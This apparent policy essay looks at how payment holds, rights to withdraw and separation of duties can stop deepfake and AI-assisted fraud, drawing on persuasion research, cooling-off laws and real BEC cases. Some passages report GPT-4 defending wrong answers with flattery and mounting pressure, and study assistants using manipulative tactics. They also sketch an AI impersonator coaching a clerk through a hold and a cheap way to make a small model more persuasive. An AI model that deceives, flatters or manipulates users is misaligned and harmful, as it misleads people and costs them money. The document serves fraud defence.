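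The assistant equipped with those tactics seldom used urgency, which appeared in 3% of its replies about money and 0.3% of those about emotions. Its most common tactic was pleasure induction, or making a choice seem enjoyable. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. A delay meant to let panic subside would do little for someone who never panicked. Sabour and colleagues measured choices only straight after the conversation, so their experiment cannot show whether the harmful preferences would have lasted until the next day.

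The number of manipulative tactics in a transcript may be a poor guide to how long a delay should last. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with the model or read one-sided information cards, then stated their views and chose whether to commit money. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. Results also varied by topic and country, so the rate at which political persuasion fades in Britain may not tell a bank how long to hold payments.

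A company could measure how quickly the persuasion fades by running a simulated fraud on staff who had agreed to be tested at some point in the year. It could randomly assign them to wait an hour, a day or three days before deciding whether to confirm the payment. If nearly as many confirmed it after three days as after one hour, the company would know that waiting alone was not protecting it.

### When waiting helps

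Waiting helps if the pressure fades, the persuader loses contact with the person, or new information or people come in. Otherwise, the company only makes the same mistake later.

**The pressure fades.** A hold works best here if it lasts longer than the deadline in the caller's story. If the deal supposedly closes today and the bank will not release the money until tomorrow, the caller must either give up or change the story, and a changed story may make the clerk suspicious. This advantage shrinks once attackers know the rule, because they can claim a later deadline from the start.

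**The persuader loses contact.** Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which people tried to check a model's claims while still talking to it. In the study, 72 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts, many of which questioned the model's suggestions or asked it to justify them.

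When consultants questioned its original answer, GPT-4 tended to defend it, even when it was wrong. It began by adding statistics that supported its conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered and promised greater effort without changing its recommendation. After further questions, it used a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and friendly language. Walsh gives no figure for how often the consultants gave in, and GPT-4 is now old, so the study is better evidence of how a model can respond when users check its answers in the chat than of how much harm those responses do. The study's advice to check answers outside the chat is sound for newer models too, because a model that is persuading someone should not also be used to check its own claims.

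A hold does not by itself take the clerk out of the chat. During the 24 hours, an AI system posing as the chief executive's lawyer can do the following:

1. An hour after the request, it thanks the clerk and explains that the bank's delay is routine.
2. In the evening it asks whether the clerk has any concerns. The clerk mentions that the receiving account is abroad, and the system supplies a convincing reason.
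3. When the clerk considers asking a colleague, it repeats that the colleague has not yet signed the confidentiality agreement.
4. Shortly before the hold ends, it calls again in the chief executive's voice and goes over the whole case.

A human fraudster could do all this to one victim, but software can do it to thousands at once, at any hour, and can answer each doubt as it arises. In the earlier arithmetic, a shift of 10 points might have dropped to 4 after a month of silence, but one more conversation on the last day could restore it to 10. If that conversation added its full effect to the remaining 4 points, the shift would be 14 points, and the wait would have made things worse.

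Nobody yet knows which of these is closer to the truth for conversations with AI. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to content with the same bias could produce increasingly large shifts in opinions and voting preferences, but its experiments used a simulated search engine, Twitter feed and voice assistant, not extended arguments with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data that may help answer it, with more than 30,000 conversational turns from 770 Italian adults over four rounds.

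Payment software can enforce a 24-hour delay, but it cannot stop the caller from ringing the clerk's private phone during that time. Such contact matters less if a colleague whom the caller has not reached decides whether to release the money.

**New information or people come in.** Reflection alone is a poor way to detect a lie. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, people's sense that their partner had lied barely correlated (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims also persuaded about as well as accurate ones. A clerk who only thinks back over the conversation has just the caller's claims to work with.

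Checking every claim is seldom practical either. At the rates in the most persuasive political setups, a conversation contains about 22 claims, six or seven of them false. The clerk needs to check only one fact that must be true for the payment to be genuine, such as that the receiving account belongs to the named law firm. The hold then needs to last only until the clerk gets a reliable answer, which may take an hour during office hours or three days over a holiday weekend.

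Information about the persuader may also help, depending on what it reveals. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they believed it was politically biased. People seem to care more about whose side the speaker is on than whether it is a machine. A warning on a bank clerk's screen that "other customers have reported this account for fraud" may therefore work better than one that "this request may involve AI". However, people in the ChatGPT experiment received the information about bias before the conversation, while a warning given during a hold comes after the belief has formed.

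### Are the effects too small to matter?

Some researchers think fears about AI persuasion are exaggerated. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that messages tailored to the reader, and interactive messages designed to make the reader think, were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. David Rand, who worked on the voter experiment, told Scientific American that a shift of a couple of points is "not a huge effect", though it is substantially larger than one would expect from a campaign advertisement.

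The experiments also gave AI favourable conditions. Researchers paid the participants, who stayed for conversations that most people would never start. Outside a study, a chatbot has to compete with other messages and overcome people's lack of interest in politics. Most of the effect is also gone after ten months.

These are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot can transform an electorate in one conversation. But the voter experiment may understate how well AI can persuade a victim of fraud, because its participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025) and a victim does not. The finding about interaction also conflicts with a much larger experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which conversations were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word written message with one model and 52% more with another. The two studies broadly agree on tailoring, because personal information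 added less than one point in every version that Hackenburg and colleagues tried.

AI may become more persuasive than it is now. In the same experiments, models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Differences in later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points.

Persuasive models are also becoming cheap to make. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on tens of thousands of earlier conversations, predicted which reply would be most persuasive, and the system sent that one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of a version of GPT-4o. Somebody could do the same without a large budget or permission from an AI company.

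For a company's payment rules, the low cost of AI persuasion matters more than the average effect of a conversation. A fraudster needs only one clerk to act, whereas an election campaign has to sway many people slightly. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that in mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches can matter more than the message's strength, because reach varies far more. They add that authentication and verification systems can keep AI from reaching its targets. A company that filters unknown callers therefore removes some of the attacker's advantage.

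Suppose an attempt on one clerk costs a human team $500 in working time and a success brings in $2 million. The team breaks even if one in 4,000 attempts succeeds. If software cuts the cost to $5, one in 400,000 is enough. A hold that stopped 60% of otherwise successful frauds would raise the required rate only to one in 160,000, so the attacker would have little reason to stop. The hold would still help companies, because six in ten of those that would have lost $2 million would keep it.

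## Choose a delay: waiting before an act takes effect or a right to undo it

A clerk may still believe the caller when a 24-hour hold ends. A clerk who then does nothing will lose the money if the payment system is set to release it automatically, but keep it if the system is set to cancel any payment that nobody confirms again.

A right to withdraw always has the less protective default, because the act stands unless someone notices the mistake in time and reverses it.

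| Design | If nobody does anything | What has to happen to stop a fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Hold with automatic release | The payment goes out | Someone discovers the fraud and cancels in time |
| Hold with reconfirmation | The payment lapses | The person asked to confirm refuses or never replies |
| Right to withdraw | The payment stands | Someone discovers the fraud in time, and the recipient can still be made to return the money |

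Rights to withdraw are suited to purchases from legitimate sellers, and most of the evidence about them comes from such purchases. A shop with a known address will usually return a customer's money. The defendants in the 2026 indictment allegedly converted the money they took into cryptocurrency, so a legal right to reclaim it would have been of little use.

### Rights to withdraw in American and European law

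The best-known American example covers door-to-door sales. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, traces the idea to a British law of 1964. Michigan passed a similar law in 1965, and other states followed. A national rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took effect in 1974 and gives buyers three days to cancel. According to FindLaw, the rule covers door-to-door sales over $25 and also sales at trade shows.

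Supporters of the rule wanted to protect customers from something close to manipulation. Witnesses at the FTC's hearings described sellers who got into homes by posing as survey takers or offering free gifts, and then stayed until the householder gave in. Customers can't end a sales pitch at home by walking out, as they can in a shop.

American lawmakers considered stronger designs. In 1968 the House of Representatives voted to require lenders to disclose the terms of loans secured by a borrower's home three days before the transaction. House and Senate negotiators replaced this wait with a right to cancel for three business days afterwards, and their report gives no reason for the change. The National Consumer Law Center drafted a model law that used a hold with reconfirmation, under which a sale made away from the seller's premises would not bind buyers until they confirmed it in writing.

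The European Union gives buyers more time. Directive 2011/83/EU gives them 14 days to withdraw from contracts made at a distance or away from the trader's premises, and for goods the period starts on delivery. Since June 2026, an amendment, Directive (EU) 2023/2673, has required traders who sell through a website or app to provide a clearly labelled withdrawal function there. The function saves buyers from finding an address or writing a letter, but they still have to decide to withdraw.

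### How rarely buyers cancel

In 2010 Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer questions. Of these, 155 gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Among the businesses that gave notice, 35% said that no customer ever cancelled within three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. Only 3% said that a tenth or more of their customers cancelled.

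Two surveys for the FTC in 1981 had found much the same. In one, of more than 1,400 consumers, none of those who had bought from a door-to-door seller had used the rule to cancel. In the other, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

The right may be useful even if few buyers use it. Most buyers may have been content, since only 28 in the consumer survey said they were less than very satisfied. Sovern also acknowledges in Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that sellers may have responded to the rule by offering better deals. But in 2014 Sovern thought it implausible that such rare cancellations would deter a dishonest seller. The businesses that agreed to answer were probably more scrupulous than those that refused, so the survey may have missed the customers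 who most needed protection.

Some buyers don't know about the right to cancel. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. Sovern did not assign sellers to one practice or the other, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, one seller admitted to avoiding the subject because raising it might give a customer the idea of cancelling.

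People also grow attached to what they have chosen. In one experiment that Sovern cites, researchers handed out mugs and chocolate bars at random, and about nine in ten people refused to swap the one they got for the other. Buyers who expect to cancel if they have doubts often fail to do so. A right to withdraw can therefore help a seller close the sale, and 31% of the sellers who answered a question about this thought it made customers more willing to buy. Someone posing as the chief executive could similarly reassure the clerk that the bank can always recall the payment.

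Asking people to confirm may work better than leaving them to cancel. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that customers offered a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. None of these studies directly compares a hold that requires reconfirmation with one that releases automatically, so the case for reconfirmation rests mainly on how rarely people cancel.

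Lawmakers have nevertheless kept adding cooling-off periods. In *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts*, Atwell (2015) argues that such rules have survived because their justification changed, not because they solved the intended problems.

### Waiting while anger passes

A hold can prevent harm even if nobody cancels the act. Someone who tries to buy a handgun in a rage and must wait several days will not have that gun while the rage lasts. The buyer may still collect it the following week, but by then the danger may have passed.

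*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) tests the effect of waiting periods using changes in American state laws between 1970 and 2014. It compares the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period, typically two to seven days, with the change over the same years in other states. This removes the effect of national trends and of lasting differences between states. It estimates that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%.

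States that chose to adopt a waiting period may also have made other changes that reduced violence. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states without one. The wait applied from 1994 to 1998, and the estimate was again 17%. The law also required background checks, so the researchers had to separate the effect of the checks statistically. Policing or drug use may also have changed more in some states than in others. Even so, the agreement between the two estimates is fairly strong evidence that a few days' delay saved lives.

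Homicides by other means did not rise significantly, so there was little sign that killers switched methods. The evidence on suicide is weaker. Gun suicides fell by an estimated 7% to 11% over the full period, but this result did not hold up when the model allowed each state its own long-term trend. In some versions of the model, there were also signs that people partly switched to other methods.

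Grimm and Mengel found that anger can cool within minutes (*Let me sleep on it*, 2010; published in *Economics Letters* in 2011). They had 168 students in Maastricht play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 10 euros and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject a low offer out of resentment, even though it costs them money. Half of the pairs played in the usual way. In the other half, the second player saw the offer, then spent about ten minutes filling in a questionnaire before deciding.

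Without the delay, nobody accepted an offer of 1 euro, and 16% accepted 2 euros. With the delay, 66% accepted 1 euro and 75% accepted 2 euros. The difference is large, but the exact percentages are unreliable because only 42 people responded to offers in each condition, and not all of those offers were low.

A designer should be careful with this result, because the delay made people more likely to say yes. A fraud victim's mistake is usually to agree, and the experiment gives no reason to think that a pause makes people agree less. The other side can also adapt to a delay. With acceptance rates like these, a proposer who knows about the delay would earn about 6 euros on average by offering 1 or 2, compared with 5 euros from an equal split. Proposers in the delayed games did offer somewhat less.

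Longer waits don't always have this effect either. In a large internet experiment, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (*Cooling-Off in Negotiations*) found that a 24-hour wait reduced rejections when players were dividing tickets for a lottery with large prizes, but not when they were dividing cash.

### Utah's 72-hour wait

In May 2012 Utah became the first American state to put a 72-hour waiting period for abortion into effect. A woman had to attend an information visit in person at least three days before the procedure. For *Utah's 72-Hour Waiting Period for Abortion* (2016), Roberts, Turok, Belusa and their colleagues recruited 500 women at these visits and reached 309 of them by telephone three weeks later.

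Of those 309, 86% had had an abortion and 8% were no longer seeking one. Most of the others had miscarried, had found out they were not pregnant, or were still seeking an abortion.

The wait may not have changed the minds of that 8%. Earlier research had found that between 2% and 7% of women who came for an abortion did not have one even where there was little or no compulsory wait, in some cases because of miscarriage. Roberts and colleagues also measured how certain the women were at the first visit. Of the 27 women who were no longer seeking an abortion, were undecided or had passed the clinic's time limit, 11 had already said at that visit that they would prefer to have the baby, and nine had preferred abortion but felt conflicted. Only seven, about 2% of those interviewed, had clearly wanted an abortion. More than a third of the women who enrolled did not complete the second interview,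 and they may have differed from those who did.

The wait was also much longer than the law required. Women who had an abortion waited eight days on average, most often because no earlier appointment was available. The extra visit cost them $44 on average, and 6% had to tell an employer, a relative or someone else about the abortion to attend. One woman passed the clinic's time limit because of the wait. Another reached 13 weeks while arranging money, childcare and travel, and no longer felt comfortable going ahead.

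Earlier studies summarised by Roberts and colleagues suggest that requiring a second visit matters more than the length of the wait. They found no effect of 24-hour waits on abortion rates, but associated two-visit requirements with fewer abortions, more travel to other states and more abortions in the second trimester. A designer who considers only the length of a wait may therefore badly underestimate the burden a rule imposes.

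### Setting the terms of a hold

The designer first has to decide which acts to delay. A hold suits acts that are hard to reverse, do serious harm if they are mistakes, and are rarely so urgent that a day matters. Payments to new accounts usually fit this description. If an act is easy to reverse, a right to withdraw may be enough and burdens honest users less.

The rule for when to impose a delay should depend on the act, such as a payment above $50,000 to an account added in the past month, and not on how certain the clerk sounds. Delaying only people who seem unsure would inconvenience fewer people. In Utah, uncertainty at the first visit was the best predictor of whether a woman would go ahead, and clinics commonly encourage patients who feel conflicted to take more time. But looking for uncertainty does not work against manipulation, because a successful deception leaves its victim confident.

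A threshold needs to cover the total, not just each payment. Arup's employee made 15 transfers. If a company delays only single payments above $50,000, a caller can ask for several payments of $49,000. Adding up all payments to the same account over a week prevents this, though the caller may then supply several accounts.

The evidence does not identify an ideal length. Sovern found that American lawmakers chose three days largely by intuition, and witnesses before the FTC suggested periods of up to a week. If a wait is too long, the people it protects can come to oppose it. A 1974 federal law required home buyers to receive certain disclosures at least 12 days before completing a purchase. Consumers angry about the delays surrounded Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers game, chanting "down with RESPA", the law's initials. Congress later amended the law, and by 2014 the rules required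 only one business day for the final disclosures.

A payment hold has to last long enough for the clerk to check the request, so the company should count it in business days. A 24-hour hold that starts at 5 p.m. on Friday ends before the supplier's office reopens, but a hold of one full business day would give the clerk a chance to call the supplier.

The starting point matters just as much. In the 1981 consumer survey, 82% of buyers received their goods after the three days had passed, so they could not judge the quality while they could still cancel. The American rule for loans secured on a home avoids a similar problem by starting the period only when the lender has made the loan and supplied all the important terms. A payment hold could start when the system has the recipient's name, the account number and the supporting documents, and restart if anyone changes them. Otherwise a caller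 could begin the hold with harmless details and replace the account number an hour before it ends.

When the time runs out, the payment should lapse unless somebody reconfirms it. Some legitimate payments will lapse because a busy employee forgot them, and suppliers will complain. The company can send reminders to make this less common, but reconfirming should take more than pressing a button marked "yes", because a deceived clerk will press it and a tired one will press it out of habit. Clerks could instead have to record whom they telephoned, on what number and what that person said. A clerk who has made no call would then have to invent one, which is much harder to do without intending to deceive.

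The other party's access to the clerk during the wait is harder to control. An AI caller can keep talking to the clerk for the entire hold, as described earlier. Sovern quotes two scholars of European consumer law who assume that a cooling-off period works partly because buyers "are no longer exposed to the aggressive sales techniques", which was reasonable when the salesman had left the house. In the Maastricht experiment, too, the proposer could not speak to the responder during the ten minutes.

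A regulator could bar a legitimate company's sales chatbot from contacting a customer until the wait is over. A fraudster would ignore the rule, so a company holding a payment has to limit what contact can achieve. It can refuse to count anything the requester sends during the hold as evidence for releasing the money. It can also avoid telling the requester exactly when the hold ends, so that a final call is harder to time.

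The last decision is who may shorten the wait. Consumer law sometimes lets the person under pressure do it, but a seller who can talk a customer into a contract can usually talk them into signing a waiver too. The National Consumer Law Center's model law made an exception for buyers who asked for immediate service in an emergency. One business in Sovern's survey said it told customers they could give up their right to cancel if they wanted work to begin at once, and Sovern doubted that this was legal.

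Neither the clerk nor the person requesting the payment should therefore be able to shorten a hold. Anyone involved should be able to lengthen it or cancel the payment, since wrongly delaying or cancelling a payment usually does less harm than wrongly releasing one. Emergencies require an override, but the person who grants it should not have been part of the conversation.

### The objection that delay is paternalistic

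Many people dislike having an institution decide that they need time to think. When American lawmakers first proposed cooling-off periods, a lawyer for Amway, a direct-selling company, predicted the "total destruction of our industry". Other critics argued that adults should be able to make a binding agreement on the spot.

The objection that delays are paternalistic applies to some holds much more than others. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2025) quotes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism as interference with someone's liberty justified only by that person's own good. By this definition, a bank acts paternalistically when it delays a customer's transfer to protect the customer. A company that delays payments made by its clerk does not, because it is protecting its own money.

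Even then, much depends on whether the customer's choice is voluntary. Joel Feinberg, another philosopher, distinguished soft paternalism, which prevents choices that people make without proper information or competence, from hard paternalism, which overrides choices they make freely. Someone who sends savings to a thief, believing the recipient is a lawyer, has not freely chosen to pay a thief. But the bank cannot tell this customer from one who knows where the money is going, so it delays both payments.

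Korobkin argues in *Libertarian Welfarism* (2009) that a government cannot practically write a different rule for each person, so a paternalistic rule that helps many people must also harm many. Colin Camerer and four colleagues had already proposed a way to address this problem in 2003, which they called asymmetric paternalism. They favoured rules that greatly help people who would otherwise make a mistake and do little or no harm to everyone else.

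The comparison can be put in figures. Let p be the share of covered decisions that are mistakes, s the share of those mistakes that the delay prevents, B the average loss from a mistake and C the average cost of delaying a sound decision. Total benefits exceed total costs if

p × s × B > (1 − p) × C.

Suppose that one in 10,000 payments covered by a hold is fraudulent, that each fraud would cost $2 million and that the hold stops 60% of them. The hold saves an average of about $120 per payment, so it is worthwhile if delaying a legitimate payment costs less than that. If clerks reconfirm without checking and the hold stops only 5% of frauds, the saving falls to $10.

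Camerer and colleagues propose a stricter test than whether a rule's total benefits exceed its total harms. A rule could meet that standard by saving a few people from enormous losses, even while seriously harming many others. It would not be asymmetric, as their test requires, because careful people would be seriously harmed to protect hasty ones.

A right to withdraw meets their condition about cost fairly easily. More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered Sovern's question said that the right had cost them nothing or very little. But it was cheap partly because hardly anyone used it, and a right that people don't use also brings few benefits. A hold protects even people who do nothing, but it makes everyone wait, including those who thought carefully beforehand. For this reason, Grossmann denies that waiting periods are asymmetrically paternalistic.

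That conclusion seems too strong where waiting does almost no harm, as with an invoice that is not due for two weeks. The reply from Camerer and colleagues fails when most people have already made up their minds and time matters to them. Both conditions applied to Utah's waiting period for abortions. Steve Eliason, the legislator who sponsored it, told KQED in *Study Mandatory Waiting Period Stopped Few Abortions* that the wait would be worthwhile even if it helped only a handful of women, and asked, "what's the rush?" But for some women, waiting meant facing a clinic's time limit, taking another unpaid day off work or having to tell an employer. Counting only those who changed their minds leaves out these burdens.

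The reply also fails if the delay prevents few mistakes, because s is then close to zero and even a small burden is not worth imposing. A 24-hour hold may be such a case if the caller can keep coaching the clerk during it and the release at the end is automatic.

Institutions may be slow to notice this, because adding a wait rarely leads them to remove anything else. Grossmann asked members of the American public to make rules for someone playing a game with 25 boxes. Each box the player opened was worth $20, but one hidden box wiped out all the winnings. The rule-makers could limit how many boxes the player opened, and in one version they could also make the player wait a day before deciding. They expected waiting to make players more cautious, yet those who imposed the wait kept the limit just as strict. A company that introduces a hold should therefore check whether it can drop an older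 control, or employees will have to wait for both.

A hold comes much closer to burdening only fraudsters if people can complete the wait in advance. If the company lets staff register a supplier's account before any money is due, the hold and the check can take place during negotiations. A planned acquisition would then close on time, because the law firm's account would have cleared weeks earlier. A caller who insists on paying an unknown account this afternoon would still have to wait. A patient fraudster could also register an account early, but it would be checked before the company owed anything, when nobody could use a deadline as an excuse to skip the check.

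## Divide the task so that no one person can complete it

A hold gives the clerk time to check a payment, but a clerk who trusts the caller may not use that time. Under separation of duties, a colleague who has never spoken to the caller must check the payment before it can be sent.

### Two keys and honest books

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing secure systems, including separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys, and then no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. The idea is older than computers, and the paper's older examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. The nuclear example is a two-person rule, whereas under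 separation of duties the key holders can look at different evidence.

Early computer security research mainly served the armed forces, which wanted to keep secrets. In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that companies instead needed to keep their records correct. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting held that October, describes their policy as a combination of "well-formed transactions", separation of duties and an audit trail.

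A well-formed transaction is a change that people can make only through an approved program, which always takes the records from one correct state to another. For example, when an employee pays a $10,000 invoice, the program lowers both the bank balance and the debt to the supplier by $10,000, so the books still agree. The employee cannot type in a new balance.

A company's accounts can be consistent with each other and still not match what happened. For example, a program can correctly record the payment of a forged invoice. Nash and Poland explain in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* that separation of duties is meant to keep the records consistent with reality. The computer usually can't check whether goods arrived or who owns an account, so the company relies on the people who carry out the separate steps. This works only if each person checks what actually happened, not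 just what the previous person entered.

### Fixed roles and roles for each payment

Nash and Poland describe a purchasing department with three kinds of employee. Clerks record invoices, purchasing officers verify that the goods came at the agreed price, and supervisors authorise payment. Under a fixed division, nobody ever does another group's work, so an auditor can check the system by reading the list of who holds which role.

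Real offices divide work less strictly than this. A purchasing officer with nothing to do helps the clerks with a backlog, and a supervisor may verify an especially complicated invoice, but a well-run office never lets one person do two steps on the same invoice. Nash and Poland therefore propose dividing duties by transaction. Employees may do any step they are authorised for, provided they have done no other step on that item.

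*Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) shows how software can enforce this division of tasks by keeping each item's history in its record. In one example, a clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it and another clerk issues the cheque. If Tom prepared the voucher and Dick approved it, the computer rejects Tom's attempt to issue the cheque but accepts Harry's. It would reject Harry's too if Dick had not yet approved the voucher. Tom can still issue cheques for vouchers that other people prepared.

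Assigning roles separately for each transaction takes fewer staff than fixing them in advance. With three fixed roles, a company needs six people, two for each role, to keep making payments when any one employee is away. It needs only four if everyone is trained and authorised for all three roles. However, each of the four then has more power, so an attacker can start with whichever of them is easiest to fool.

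Separation of duties can also fail when a rule checks only one record at a time. A supplier's bank details and a payment to that supplier are separate records, so a rule that checked only the payment would let an employee change the details on Monday and release the payment on Friday. Sandhu noticed a similar problem and wanted the software to stop supervisors from approving cheques for accounts they had created. The software can check this because the account's record includes its creator's name.

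### A supplier changes its bank account

Business email compromise is fraud in which criminals pose as a business contact or a senior colleague, often through a forged or stolen email account. In a common version, an email that appears to come from a known supplier gives new bank details. The Singapore Police Force's *Operation Frontier+ III* (2026) describes a commodity trading firm that received such an email on 28 April 2026, from an address that matched the supplier's except for two swapped letters. The firm sent US$6.6 million to an account in Oman the next day, and a day later the real supplier said it had not changed its bank. Police and the bank recovered all the money. The supplier would have given the same answer if the firm had telephoned on 28 April, before it paid.

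A company can make that call a condition of payment by dividing the work among three people:

1. An accounts clerk receives the email and enters the new account number. The software marks the account as unconfirmed and blocks payments to it.
2. A purchasing officer telephones the supplier on the number in the signed contract and asks for the new account number. The officer can't see what the clerk entered, and types in what the supplier reads out. The software compares the two numbers.
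3. If they match, a finance manager compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record, and releases the payment.

The software blocks any other order and stops anyone from doing two of the steps. If somebody changes the account number after the call, the confirmation lapses and the officer has to call again. Nash and Poland's design has this feature. When a change to the data invalidates earlier steps, the software replaces the names of the people who carried them out with a "not yet executed" marker.

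Hiding the number from the officer is a small addition to the usual advice. Scam.SG's *Business Email Compromise Losses Surge 193% in Singapore* (2026), a guide from a commercial anti-scam site, tells staff to read the new number back to the supplier and record who confirmed it. But a busy officer may record a confirmation without calling, and a distracted supplier may say yes without listening. An officer who has never seen the number has to ask someone for it. The officer could still ask the clerk instead of the supplier, so hiding the number makes it awkward to skip the call but not impossible.

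A deceiver now has three people to satisfy, and they are looking at different things.

| Person | Evidence | What the deceiver must do |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts clerk | The supplier's email | Send a convincing message, perhaps from the supplier's real mailbox |
| Purchasing officer | A call to the number in the contract | Control the supplier's telephone, or deceive whoever answers it |
| Finance manager | The order, the delivery record and the invoice | Ask for money that the company's records show it owes |

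How much each of these obstacles helps depends on the fraud. Scam.SG describes criminals who break into a mailbox, wait until a large payment is due and then reply within the genuine conversation. The debt is real and only the bank account is false, so the finance manager's records will match and nearly all the protection comes from the telephone call. The finance manager's check is more useful against the false chief executive and the secret acquisition, because the company has no order, contract or board decision to match the payment.

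The attacker may also ask the company to update the supplier's telephone number first. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that to find out whether somebody called O'Hara could read a file, one must check whether O'Hara has access, can change the list of people with access, or can change who controls that list. Similarly, a company that guards its suppliers' account numbers but lets any clerk edit their telephone numbers leaves an indirect way to change the account numbers. Changes to contact details therefore need the same three steps, with the call going to the old number.

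### Which division would have stopped the Arup fraud?

The Arup employee who paid out about US$25 million at the request of a fake chief financial officer was on a call with what appeared to be several colleagues. Baron Chan, a senior Hong Kong police officer, thought the call had put subtle peer pressure on the employee, Tech Monitor reports. The first message had mentioned a secret transaction, and the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post. The fraud came to light when the employee raised the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen.

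Public accounts of the case do not explain how Arup divided its payment work, so one can only test possible divisions against what happened.

The fraud might still have succeeded if one employee in the Hong Kong office had entered the transfers and another had released them. The second employee would have seen correctly entered payments and heard from a trusted colleague that the chief financial officer had ordered them. That employee might have asked for proof, or might have joined the next video call and been convinced by it.

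Confirming the five accounts with their owners, as in the supplier example, would not have helped either, because the owners were the fraudsters or were working with them and would have confirmed everything. When the payee is new, the payment has to be confirmed with the person who supposedly requested it.

The best candidate is therefore a rule that, before the first payment to a new account, somebody other than the employee on the call must telephone the chief financial officer's office on a number from the company directory. This would very probably have worked, because contact with headquarters ended the fraud. The transfers averaged about US$1.7 million, so even a call that exposed the fraud after the third transfer would have saved about US$20 million.

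The faces on the screen added no evidence because the fraudsters controlled the whole meeting. The strength of a confirmation depends on how many independent channels it comes through, and this one came through a single channel.

Later frauds have imitated separation of duties more closely. In March 2025 a finance director in Singapore received a WhatsApp message from a false chief financial officer. A supposed lawyer then had the director sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the director joined a video call with imitations of the chief executive and other executives (Mothership's *Finance director in S'pore transfers S$670,000 to scammers who used deepfake* (2025)). Police in Singapore and Hong Kong traced and withheld the more than US$499,000 that the director transferred. As in the 2026 American indictment, a request from one person and instructions from another can look to the employee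 like a proper division of work, although both come from the same gang.

Banks are vulnerable too. A false WhatsApp identity and a cloned lawyer's voice reportedly helped scammers get $108 million transferred out of the Italian bank Fideuram. About €36 million was still missing when IBTimes UK published *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026).

### An honest executive with a false order

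A larger case from Singapore shows how a payment can pass through several people after only one has been deceived directly. According to the police account of Operation Frontier+ III, the chief executive of a Singapore-based company took a WhatsApp call on 9 April 2026 from someone posing as the chairman of the firm's headquarters. The caller put the chief executive in charge of an acquisition, and the chief executive told the chief financial officer to arrange the money. Between 13 and 17 April, US$36.3 million left the company's accounts, roughly three-quarters of it from a subsidiary in Luxembourg. The fraud ended on 17 April, when the chief executive asked the real chairman about the acquisition. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong seized a little under US$21 million.

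At least two senior people took part, and a separate-channel check between them would have failed. If the chief financial officer had hung up and called the chief executive on a number from the directory, the real chief executive would have answered and sincerely confirmed the order. The check has to go back to the source of the claim, in this case the chairman. The chief financial officer could be required to record on the payment form who first requested the payment, who has spoken to that person, and on which number.

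Saltzer and Schroeder's promise that no single deception is enough holds only if the key holders each check something for themselves. If they take each other's word, one deception can lead both to turn their keys.

This case also affects how to read the national figures. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) puts losses from business email compromise at S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026, up 193.1% from S$19.5 million a year earlier. Reported cases rose from 156 to 262, while losses from all scams fell 17.9%. Business email compromise made up under 2% of scam cases but about 14% of the money lost.

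Mothership (2026) converts the US$36.3 million to S$46.5 million. If the police counted that sum in full, one fraud accounts for about four-fifths of the half-year's losses, and without it the total would have fallen. The Oman transfer would account for most of the rest, leaving a little over S$2 million across the other 260 cases. The number of cases did rise by 67.9%, but the percentage for losses reflects two very large payments more than the typical company's losses. This is a reason for designers to apply the strictest division of duties to the largest payments.

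The figures for the rest of the year are harder to interpret. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Business Email Compromise Scams* (2026) reports at least 414 cases and $63.9 million in losses since 1 January. That is only $6.6 million above the June figure, yet AsiaOne's *Police recover $16.4m lost by petrochemical company to business email compromise scam* (2026) reports that a single company lost S$16.4 million in October before the police helped to recover it. The two totals may count losses differently, so the difference between them is unreliable.

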